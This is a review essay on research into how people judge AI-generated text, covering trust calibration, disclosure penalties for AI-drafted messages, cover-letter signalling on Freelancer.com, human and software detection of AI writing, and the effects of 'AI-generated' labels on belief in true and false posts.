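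To simulate a system that expressed its confidence more accurately, the researchers then kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because those who suspected an error rarely knew the right answer. Across these experiments, participants went along with the AI 82% of the time. In the cases where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

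These readers were much like bystanders, with a finished text, little expertise and no way to check. But the size of the calibration gap depends heavily on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and all three models are now old. Someone who puts 85% on every answer would over-trust by 30 points on the GPT-3.5 questions and under-trust by 10 points with a system that is right 95% of the time. The discrimination gap should carry over better because AUC doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, though it does depend on how easy the errors are to spot, which may have changed with newer models.

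### Do people know how accurate an AI is?

People can also trust an AI too little. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed each of 377 people 160 photographs of faces. Participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. The recommendation appeared unrequested, much like a search summary.

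The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants who had received no information about it later estimated its accuracy at 67% on average, and those who had been told it was about 76% estimated 68%. These averages hide larger individual errors. A typical uninformed participant's estimate was 18 points too high or too low, compared with 14 points for a typical informed participant, so the information did help some people. Both groups also thought the AI was more reliable when it said "over" than when it said "under", although it was right 73% of the time when it said "over" and 80% when it said "under".

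Participants also revised their estimates cautiously. When the AI classified someone as over 21, participants who had put the chance of that between 40% and 50% raised it by about eight percentage points. The AI gave this answer for 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were not, so Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 45% to about 69% if the AI's errors were unrelated to the participant's. Because both judged the same photograph, the right increase is smaller than that, but probably larger than eight points. Participants' accuracy rose from 62% before the advice to 66% after it, still ten points below the AI's.

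This looks like the reverse of what Steyvers and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Everyone has some experience of guessing ages, and the AI gave no reasons. In the earlier study, participants mostly knew little about the subject and read a fluent explanation.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice a bad source. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two options, and then received advice from an assistant on five of them. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the third of the four experiments, which had 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong option on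 this question, and the table shows how many students switched to that option.

| | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each question relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record did not significantly affect reliance (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). An earlier experiment without feedback ended with questions students were unsure about. On these, the assistant persuaded 90% of students after being right every time and 89% after being wrong every time. Yet on two-option questions, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right if people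 notice and choose the opposite answer.

The one-line hints are closest to what a bystander sees, because the students could not argue or ask for reasons. The hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. A clinic's reply or a search summary usually gives some reasons, so its influence may lie in between. The participants were psychology students answering deliberately difficult questions, and they had little chance to learn from only five.

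With more practice, people can get much better at judging AI answers. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 AI answers using only the AI's stated confidence, and told them whether each judgment was right. When the confidence scores were reliable, hits rose from 72% to 90% between the first and last ten trials, and false alarms fell from 48% to 18%. These rates correspond to a rise in *d′* from about 0.6 to 2.2, but few bystanders get feedback on 50 answers from the same system.

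### Asking about AI makes people think of it

Participants in all these experiments knew that their task was to judge advice, a task that ordinary recipients don't have. Consistent with Levine's truth-default theory, *Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019) reports that people seldom assess truthfulness unprompted. So when researchers ask people in a survey, "How much do you trust this AI-written message?", the question itself may create the doubt that people report.

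It may also change how people read. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts who were unsure who had written a research summary shifted their attention from its scientific merit to signs of AI, such as the word "delve".

A question that mentions AI can make participants begin to wonder about it, even if they have no wish to please the researcher. This is a different problem from participants guessing the hypothesis and trying to please the researcher. On that second problem, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with more than 12,000 people in which explicitly stating the hypothesis did not change the results.

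An uninformed control group shows how much merely mentioning possible AI use affects people's ratings. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) compares people who know that a person wrote a message, people who know that AI wrote it, people who are told that AI may have written it, and people who are told nothing about AI. The last group is the control, and its members are in the position of ordinary recipients. Researchers can compare its ratings with those of the third group, and can also infer from them how likely its members implicitly think AI use is.

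Researchers can use behavioural traces to study suspicion without asking readers about it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines online reviews in which readers raise the possibility of AI authorship unprompted. However, reviewers are a small and vocal part of the readership, and silence may mean trust or indifference. A higher rate of suspicion in one category does not prove bias either, since that category may contain more AI-written books. To measure how accurate these suspicions are, researchers would have to find out whether AI wrote the books.

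With delayed disclosure, people read and rate a text before they hear about AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants answered five questions about a text, learned that AI had supposedly generated or edited a certain percentage of it, and answered the same questions again. The text stays the same, so a change in a reader's answers can't come from its quality. But repeating the questions makes the purpose obvious, and people may feel they ought to change their answers. A second group that rates the text twice without hearing about AI would show how much answers change anyway. The design also needs some texts with errors, because otherwise it can detect a shift in overall ratings but not a change in how well readers tell sound texts from flawed ones.

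### Rating scales have no correct answer

Psychologists have validated several trust scales. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews a three-item version that responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts whether people intend to rely on it, but cautions that a high or low score cannot by itself show good judgment. People's ratings can also differ from their behaviour. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues that ended with questions students were unsure about, students who received no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed both equally often.

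*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) likewise found that preferring AI's advice did not change people's behaviour when money was at stake. One item in its trustworthiness scale is "The advisor consistently gave their best answer", which someone could agree with even if they thought the adviser was sincere but incompetent.

Incentivised bets give people a reason to report what they really believe. Kovach and colleagues tied the chance of a $6 bonus to the squared error of one randomly chosen estimate, so a participant effectively bet on their own Brier score. Suppose a reader thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of

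0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

while exaggerating to 90% gives

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

so the honest report gives the best chance of winning. The researchers simply told participants that honesty would maximise their chances, because earlier work had found that detailed explanations of the rule led to less truthful answers. Their question about the AI's overall accuracy came in an unpaid survey at the end, so those figures are less secure than the estimates about faces.

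A bet used to measure trust has to involve the kind of trust being studied. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people received 100 points and could send some to an AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to give back. People gain by sending points if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives, so one could check their trust against its actual behaviour. But the game measures expected generosity and willingness to take risks, so it is weak evidence of whether someone would believe the AI about a drug.

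### Reliance may be forced

Some researchers measure trust by watching what people do instead of asking for ratings. In one experiment described by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or hand them to an automated aid. The researchers calculated the ideal number of images to hand over. Delegating more, such as 18, counted as over-trust, and delegating fewer, such as 10, counted as under-trust. But a participant might also delegate 18 images because they were tired. Schlicker and colleagues note that time pressure and conformity can also lead to behaviour that looks like trust.

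*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring reliance separately from trust. The two can differ even when people are free to choose. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of the social barriers to approaching an expert. Reliance is an even worse measure of trust for bystanders, because they may have no alternative to the AI.

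One way to measure trust separately from forced use is to let people bet on whether the AI is right. For example, a caller who has to use an airline's AI agent could choose between winning a prize if the agent's answer about a refund is right and having a 70% chance of winning the same prize. Repeating the choice with different odds shows roughly how likely the caller thinks the answer is to be right, however much they need the agent. Another way is to offer an alternative with a known drawback, such as a five-minute wait for a human, and record who takes it and whether they take it more often when the agent is wrong. Behavioral data, such as clicks on the links below a search summary, are easier to collect, but a reader may skip the links out of trust, haste or lack of interest.

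### Sincerity and effort are harder to check

Recipients care about more than accuracy. A person who receives an apology wants to know whether the sender means it, and perhaps whether the sender put any effort into it. Schlicker and colleagues point out that nobody can directly observe the true value of a trait such as personality or cognitive ability. Nobody can directly observe sincerity either.

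Researchers can sometimes come close to knowing whether senders are sincere by recording what they believe before they write. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues did this almost as a by-product. Some of the advisers were human participants who had already answered the questions and then had to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question, they persuaded people 50% of the time when arguing for the answer they had given and 48% of the time when arguing against it. The experiment therefore recorded which advisers were sincere, but it measured only whether people were persuaded and did not ask those people to judge sincerity. This approach works for beliefs about physics but would be harder to use with an apology, because the sender's own report of regret may not be honest or accurate.

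Effort is easier to measure, at least in part. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared the time and effort people expected AI to save on simple tasks with the actual savings, and found that people overestimated both. Researchers could also time people as they write messages with and without AI, and ask recipients to guess how long each message took. A recipient who guesses thirty seconds for an AI-assisted message that the sender spent ten minutes correcting would be measurably wrong. But time is only a proxy for care, since a slow typist may spend longer on a message that means less to them.

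## How do recipients judge people who send AI-drafted messages?

Unless someone mentions AI, recipients give the sender of an AI-written message as much credit as if the sender had written it all. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed this in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, a late 2024 study of 647 people in the United States. Each participant imagined receiving one of four emails: a thank-you note from a close friend, a stranger's application to be their nanny, an application for a data analyst job, or a colleague's comments on a marketing project. ChatGPT had drafted all four, and the researchers had barely edited them.

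Readers rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that zero is the average and one unit is roughly the usual spread between readers. Within each scenario, everyone read the same email, and the groups differed only in what they learned about its origin.

| What readers learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
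| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI generated the whole message and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The difference between 0.39 and 0.43 could easily be due to chance. So readers who heard nothing about AI treated the email as Alex's own work, as truth-default theory predicts. Merely raising the possibility that AI was used lowered Alex's rating slightly.

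### How likely did readers think AI was?

The rating from the unsure group can be turned into a probability. Suppose that a reader who is unsure averages the two impressions they would have if they knew, weighted by how likely each is. If *p* is the chance that AI wrote the message, then

*unsure* = (1 − *p*) × *human* + *p* × *AI*

and therefore

*p* = (*human* − *unsure*) / (*human* − *AI*) = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

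Readers in this group rated Alex as if there were about a 19% chance that AI had written the email. The figure ranged from 14% for the cover letter to 24% for the nanny's application. Readers who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as if that chance were about zero.

Participants may not have believed that the chance was 19%. Zhu and Molnar point out that accusing an honest friend is a worse mistake than being a little naive, so a reader might put the chance at 40% and still rate Alex kindly. People may also prefer not to think that their friends use chatbots to write to them. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI for a message to someone else, but that only 34% of the people close to them had.

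The 19% figure could be too high, even though 46% of the participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. On average, participants had done this on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of days. Even if AI had helped with every message they sent on those days, only about 16% of their messages would have involved it (assuming they sent equal numbers each day). Presumably few people run every message through a chatbot, and fewer still send the result unedited, as Alex did. On the other hand, people probably use AI more for cover letters than for arranging lunch, and some may not admit to using it.

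Nobody knows how wrong the unsure readers were. Readers who were told nothing were too trusting by their own standards if any such messages come from AI. Ratings differed by 1.33 units between messages known to come from a human and messages known to come from AI, so these readers overrated senders on average by 1.33 units times the true share of AI messages. If that share is 30%, the error is about 0.4 units.

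Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment with 654 new participants to see whether people had become warier. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they had not. This time the messages included a post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect others of using it. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day judged Alex slightly less harshly when they knew about the AI, but trusted messages as much as everyone else did when they weren't told how the messages were written.

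### Why effort matters

In the second experiment, readers also estimated how much time and thought the sender had put into the message and how well it reflected the sender's feelings. Those who knew that AI had written it gave lower estimates for all three. Those who were told nothing about how it was written assumed as much thought as those who knew that a person had written it. According to Dolan, the lower estimates of effort and of how well the message reflected the sender's feelings statistically accounted for the whole drop in ratings. This fits the idea that people value messages for the effort behind them, though readers who already think less of the sender may rate everything lower.

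Economists would call the effort a signal. Signalling theory, which Michael Spence introduced to economics in 1973, explains how an action can prove something that words cannot. Anybody can claim to be sorry, but suppose that a proper apology takes 20 minutes to write, and that one person would spend an hour to save the friendship while another would spend five minutes at most. Only the first will write the apology, so the friend who receives it learns which kind of person sent it. The same is true if a writing aid cuts the time to ten minutes. But if a chatbot cuts it to one minute, both people will send an apology, and the friend cannot tell from it which kind of person the sender is.

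In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) define a "mental proof" as an action that gives others good reason to believe a fact about a person's mind, such as that they care or understand. Costly signals are one kind. Another is saying something that would be hard to say without knowing the subject. A good apology does both, because it takes effort and describes what happened and why it hurt in enough detail to show that the writer understands.

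AI weakens the second kind of proof less evenly than the first. A chatbot can't mention that the cancelled dinner was also a birthday unless the sender types that in, so an apology that mentions the birthday still shows that the sender remembered it. But a chatbot can explain why a forgotten birthday would hurt, which used to be harder for the sender than remembering the date.

A weaker signal should also make unkind messages count for less. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with 399 people, using messages from an acquaintance with or without the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". In their first study, readers rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write such a message. The researchers then calculated

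*validity for warmth* = *warm* / (*warm* + *cold*)

A message that a warm person would very probably write (8) and a cold person probably wouldn't (2) scores 0.8. A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence about the sender's character.

Readers took an apology as stronger evidence of warmth, and a message blaming them as stronger evidence of coldness, when the message had no AI label. In the second study, the label made people who sent thanks or apologies seem less warm, but it did not lower the warmth ratings of people who boasted or blamed. Readers seem to have treated labeled messages as weaker evidence of what the sender was like. If they had simply disliked AI users, all four ratings would have fallen.

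### What cover letters stopped predicting

Alex is fictional, so no reader could check these impressions against a real person. Employers, however, do find out to some extent what kind of worker sent an application. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it was written and, above all, how closely it engaged with the particular job. They also estimated from click records how long each worker spent reading the advert and replying. The site added its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and employers could not see who used it.

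| | Before ChatGPT | After AI writing spread |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in price with the same effect on hiring as a much better proposal (one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in a hired worker's chance of a five-star finish for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with five stars. They spent only about a minute and a half on average, but employers could learn something from even that much care. Proposals from the AI tool averaged 11.9 points, and the ones that workers had spent longer on scored *lower*. Time spent still predicted a good job almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the text.

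This is a much better test than an imagined email because it includes the outcome. But only hired workers have outcomes, and the later period contains 1,659 of them, compared with 8,185 in the earlier one. Galdin and Silbert also used a model to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

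Employers were right to lower their trust, but they may not have lowered it enough. They still favoured well-tailored proposals by the equivalent of $15 when tailoring no longer predicted a good result, though they may just have enjoyed reading them.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site in the months around the tool's launch, for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language used to build websites. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired. It also affected letters that workers wrote without the tool, since employers could not tell them apart. Employers put more weight on workers' past ratings instead.

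That helps people who already have a record. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a student in a country without a working system of qualifications. A thoughtful email to a professor might once have earned that student a reply, while a student at a famous university has other ways to be taken seriously. Still, Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring or completed jobs.

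These employers became sceptical, but Zhu and Molnar's readers did not, and the cover letter produced the least suspicion in their experiment. One reason may be that those readers saw one letter, while a typical employer on Freelancer.com went from 19 applications per job to 46, many of them suddenly polished. It could also have mattered that employers had money at stake and saw how the work turned out. Molnar told Dolan that the team is now testing whether high stakes or bad personal experiences make people suspicious.

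### The penalty for admitting it

The fall from 0.39 to −0.94 is an example of the disclosure penalty, the drop in ratings when readers learn that AI was used, even though the text is the same. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this penalty in all 13 experiments of *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which had more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

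Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a person had checked the result. This conflicts with Glikson and Asscher's earlier experiment on apologies, cited by Wojtowicz and DeDeo, in which correcting grammar with AI did no harm. The results may differ because a reader of an apology cares about the thought behind it, which correcting grammar doesn't change, while a client told that a professional used AI only for proofreading may wonder what else the AI did.

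Senders lost more trust when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they admitted it themselves. Whether a sender does better by admitting it depends on the chance of exposure. If admission lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20 (invented figures), admission preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above one half. Recipients who don't consider that AI might have been used are unlikely to expose it.

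Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work. Readers found the message less trustworthy and less authentic when they were told that AI had been involved, and they were less willing to rely on its content. They also thought it important that writers disclose such help.

The penalty is much smaller for medical messages. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Participants read replies to a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, which came with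 a note naming a human author, a note naming AI, or no note. The researchers paired the replies and notes at random, so some of the notes were false.

On a five-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed, and felt 0.43 points more cared for. A note saying that AI wrote the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a note naming a human. Satisfaction was about the same with no note as with a note naming a human, so patients who saw no note seem to have assumed a human author too.

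The two effects appeared to be independent, so they can be added. An AI draft with an honest note should satisfy patients about 0.17 points more than a doctor's reply with an honest note (0.30 − 0.13). A clinic that hides its use of AI to keep patients happy would therefore keep most of the gain in satisfaction if it disclosed that use. But doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, and satisfaction is a poor guide to whether patients would notice a wrong one.

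The seriousness of the topic made no detectable difference, which the researchers had not expected. This penalty may differ from Alex's because the recipients wanted different things. A patient asking about a side effect mostly wants to know what to do, whereas a thank-you note conveys little besides the thought behind it. The questions also differed, since Cavalier and colleagues asked about satisfaction with the exchange and Zhu and Molnar asked about the sender's character.

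### Is the penalty a bias?

The answer depends on what the recipient is judging. AI use is good evidence of how much effort the sender made. In the harshest condition, Alex had a chatbot write a thank-you message to a close friend and sent it unchanged. The friend would be right to conclude that Alex put little effort into it.

Once readers know that AI drafted the email, they can no longer use it to judge Alex's intelligence or creativity. A fair reader would judge those traits as if they had not read it. For a nanny they have never met, they might fall back on their opinion of the average applicant, and for a close friend they should rely on years of knowing them. But no group rated Alex without reading an email, so a score of −0.94 could mean that readers stopped giving Alex credit for the email or that they also marked Alex down for using AI. The results from Khadpe and colleagues suggest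 that readers only withdrew credit. The comments in Zhu and Molnar's study suggest a harsher judgment, with one participant writing that Alex "was so lazy he used AI". The labels also differed, and getting help with parts of a message is easier to forgive.

Doubting a message's accuracy because AI drafted it is fair only if AI makes more errors than the sender would on that kind of message. None of these experiments measured that. Readers in the remote-work study could judge the whole argument for themselves, and an argument is no worse because a chatbot wrote it. Authorship can matter more when readers can't check a claim. In Cavalier's survey, the note naming AI lowered satisfaction by a similar amount whether AI or a person had written the reply. Patients who believed a false note were reasoning fairly from wrong information, but the note didn't make the reply less accurate.

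Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty differently in *The transparency dilemma*. They argue that people see AI use as less legitimate, meaning less in keeping with how the job should be done. A student may think that a professor who hands over grading has broken an obligation, even if the grades are correct. That is a moral judgment, not a factual mistake, unless the student also assumes the grades are wrong. The judgment may fade as habits change. The penalty was smaller, though still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

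The clearest unfairness is that readers penalize only the senders who admit to using AI. A sender who admits to having AI write the whole message scores −0.94, while one who does the same and doesn't mention it scores 0.43. Readers rate silent senders as if none of them had used AI, but a consistent reader would trust all of them somewhat less. If 30% of silent senders had AI write the whole message, their fair average by these readers' own standards would be about zero.

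### Can readers tell for themselves?

Early studies found that readers mostly couldn't spot AI text, so they would often have to rely on senders to disclose it. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, described work from 2023 on the texts people write about themselves for dating, holiday rentals and jobs. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, readers identified the AI-written texts with 50–52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. Training people to recognise text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, raised accuracy only to about 55%. With poems, readers did slightly worse than chance.

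In later studies, how well people recognised AI text depended on who was reading. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a 2025 study of 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people who often write with language models to read 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five such readers was right for 299 of them, although some of the AI articles had been reworded to avoid detection. The readers relied on typical AI words and on subtler features of the writing.

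Experience with AI may give people the ability to detect its writing without giving them the habit of checking for it. That could reconcile this result with Zhu and Molnar, whose heavy AI users suspected nothing. Russell and colleagues hired readers to find AI-written articles, and those readers knew that some were in the set, whereas someone reading a friend's apology is not looking for signs of AI. An apology by text message also contains far fewer clues than an article, and one person reads it rather than a panel of five who vote. The models Russell and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind today's, so the same readers might now do worse, or might have learned new signs.

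The question gets harder when a person and an AI write together. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and half of them had been warned that a detector would scan the result. Judges saw one piece from each group and had to pick the human one, unaware that both writers had used AI. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The paper reports strong evidence that this was not chance, based on 1,999 comparisons. But the comparisons drew on only 21 writers, so two or three who happened to sound natural could have produced the whole difference.

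### Writers who come under suspicion wrongly

Trying harder to detect AI means accusing more innocent people. Suppose the lecturers read 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, and label as AI every essay they don't recognise as human. They would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly accuse about 29 of the other 80 students, so nearly three in four accusations would be false.

AI detectors can make the same mistake with more apparent authority. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays, and all seven flagged 18. Using AI to help with the writing made the essays look more human to the detectors, so a student who had used some AI would have been at less risk of being flagged than one who had used none. Detectors have changed since then, but Schnell points out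 that a high score shows only that a text resembles AI writing, not that a particular person used AI.

Merely suspecting someone of using AI can damage how people get on. In a 2023 study by Hohenstein and colleagues, covered by PsyPost, pairs of people chatted with or without "smart replies", the short ready-made answers in messaging apps. People saw partners they suspected of using smart replies as less cooperative, less friendly and more domineering, though some of those partners had typed every word themselves. Actually using the replies improved partners' impressions of the user.

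If a reader wrongly became certain that an honest writer had used AI for everything, the writer would lose 1.33 units on Zhu and Molnar's scale. If the reader thought there was a 50% chance of this, the writer would lose half that. The writer has almost no way to regain the loss, because people who used AI can just as easily say "I wrote this myself."

Writers on Freelancer.com who still read each advert carefully and wrote the letter themselves got less credit for the effort, even though no one accused them of using AI, because employers could no longer distinguish their letters from ones generated with a single click.

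Some readers now look for signs that a person wrote the message. Hindi (2026), in *Does a typo prove you’re human?*, reports that "Did AI write that?" has become an insult online, and that typos, which used to count against people on dating sites, can now suggest that a real person was typing. But typos are easy to fake, because anyone can ask a chatbot to add one.

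## Do AI labels help readers tell true content from false?

Readers think less of people who admit to using AI, but someone scrolling through a feed usually cares more about whether a post is true than about who sent it. Many platforms now attach AI labels, which mark content that AI made or altered. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) distinguish process labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how content was made, from harm labels, such as "could mislead people", which warn about its effect. Software can attach a process label automatically, but a harm label usually requires someone to check the claim first.

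### When does "AI-generated" tell readers anything about truth?

Like any clue to authorship, a process label bears on accuracy only if AI and human content differ in how often they are true. Suppose a feed has 50 AI posts, of which 70% are true, and 50 human posts, of which 90% are true (invented figures). A reader who knows these rates but can't judge the posts themselves should put 70% confidence in every labelled post and 90% in every other one. The feed contains 80 true posts and 20 false ones, so the reader's average confidence is

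true posts: (35 × 70% + 45 × 90%) / 80 ≈ 81%

false posts: (15 × 70% + 5 × 90%) / 20 = 75%

Even with perfect labels and a 20-point difference in accuracy, the reader's discernment is only about six points, because the 35 true AI posts carry the same label as the 15 false ones. If AI and human posts were equally accurate, discernment would be zero.

A label could still help by prompting people to read more carefully. If it does, belief in false posts should fall more than belief in true ones. Researchers can test this only by showing people both true and false posts.

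### A label that erased the difference

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested AI labels on both true and false posts. In spring 2024, 433 people in China each read eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of Weibo, a platform similar to X. GPT-4 had written all eight from articles on an official site that debunks rumours. Four explained the science correctly and four repeated the rumours. Each post appeared at random either without a label or under a red notice: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated how reliable each post was, from 1 to 5.

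The notice raised belief in the false posts and lowered it in the true ones, the opposite of what Lin and Zhang expected. The table, calculated from their regression, gives average ratings relative to a true post with the notice.

| | True posts | False posts | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| AI notice | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Effect of the notice | −0.21 | +0.71 | −0.92 |

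Without the notice, readers rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they rated the two about the same, and the 0.09-point difference could easily be chance. This is a large drop in discernment, even though average trust rose by about a quarter of a point.

The effect varied with the topic and the reader. The notice raised ratings of the false food posts by about 1.05 points, which implies a rise of only about 0.4 for the false disease posts. It raised ratings of the false food posts by 0.69 points among people with strongly negative attitudes to AI, and by 1.42 among those with the least negative attitudes. The strongly negative group also lowered their ratings of the true posts more.

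Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice makes readers think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable. They suggest that readers also see AI as competent but cold, and miss the human expertise they expect behind a good explanation. Optimism about AI in China may have strengthened the first reaction, they add. But they did not ask participants how objective or expert the posts seemed, so their explanation is untested. Readers may also have taken "detected" to mean that the platform had inspected the post and let it stand, though this is untested too.

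The choice of posts also limits the result. Fifty people rated 16 drafts beforehand, and the researchers kept only true posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Most people therefore already doubted the false posts, which left a lot of room for ratings to rise. Ratings might change differently for convincing falsehoods, which also do more damage. With only four true and four false posts, a few oddly worded ones could skew the result. A statistical check found no sign of this, but eight posts are too few for such a check to be reliable. Lin and Zhang know of no earlier study with the same pattern, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a label around it.

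### What happened with images

*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with pictures. In it, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union saw 24 social media posts that paired an image with a claim. Half the images were AI-generated, and half the claims paired with each kind of image were true. An ideal reader would therefore have ignored the label when judging whether a claim was true.

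Participants who saw no labels correctly rejected 82.1% of the false claims that came with AI images, and those who saw labels rejected 84.9%. But those who saw labels also rejected more of the true claims with AI images, and believed more of the false claims with human-made images, such as a real photograph taken out of context. Overall discernment (*d′*) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the labels shifted trust away from AI images without improving discernment.

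*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI images in political news posts lowered belief in the posts even when the claims were true. In both this study and Höltervennhoff and colleagues' image experiment, labels made false content less credible, whereas in Lin and Zhang's experiment they made it more credible. Labels reduced belief in true content in all three studies.

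### Does a label make a message less persuasive?

Other researchers have used messages that were all accurate or all misleading, so they could detect only a level shift. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) did not find one. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Participants then read an argument for the policy and answered again. GPT-4o had written every argument, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

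The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it probably removed no more than about a sixth of the effect. Ratings of the message's accuracy did not differ significantly either, although 92% of the people who saw an author label believed it. Only older participants seemed to move less for an AI author than for a human one, by about three points. Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some distrust. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people had firm opinions.

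By contrast, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that an AI label made readers rate an article as slightly less accurate. A random sample of 3,861 British adults read what looked like a BBC article about a universal basic income. A line at the end crediting ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The label also reduced readers' interest in the policy, but not their support for it. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

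These results are compatible, because a reader can follow an argument without trusting its author. They also help explain the mixed findings described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), where some researchers find a penalty for labelled messages and others don't. Asking people how persuasive a message is can give a different answer from measuring whether they change their minds.

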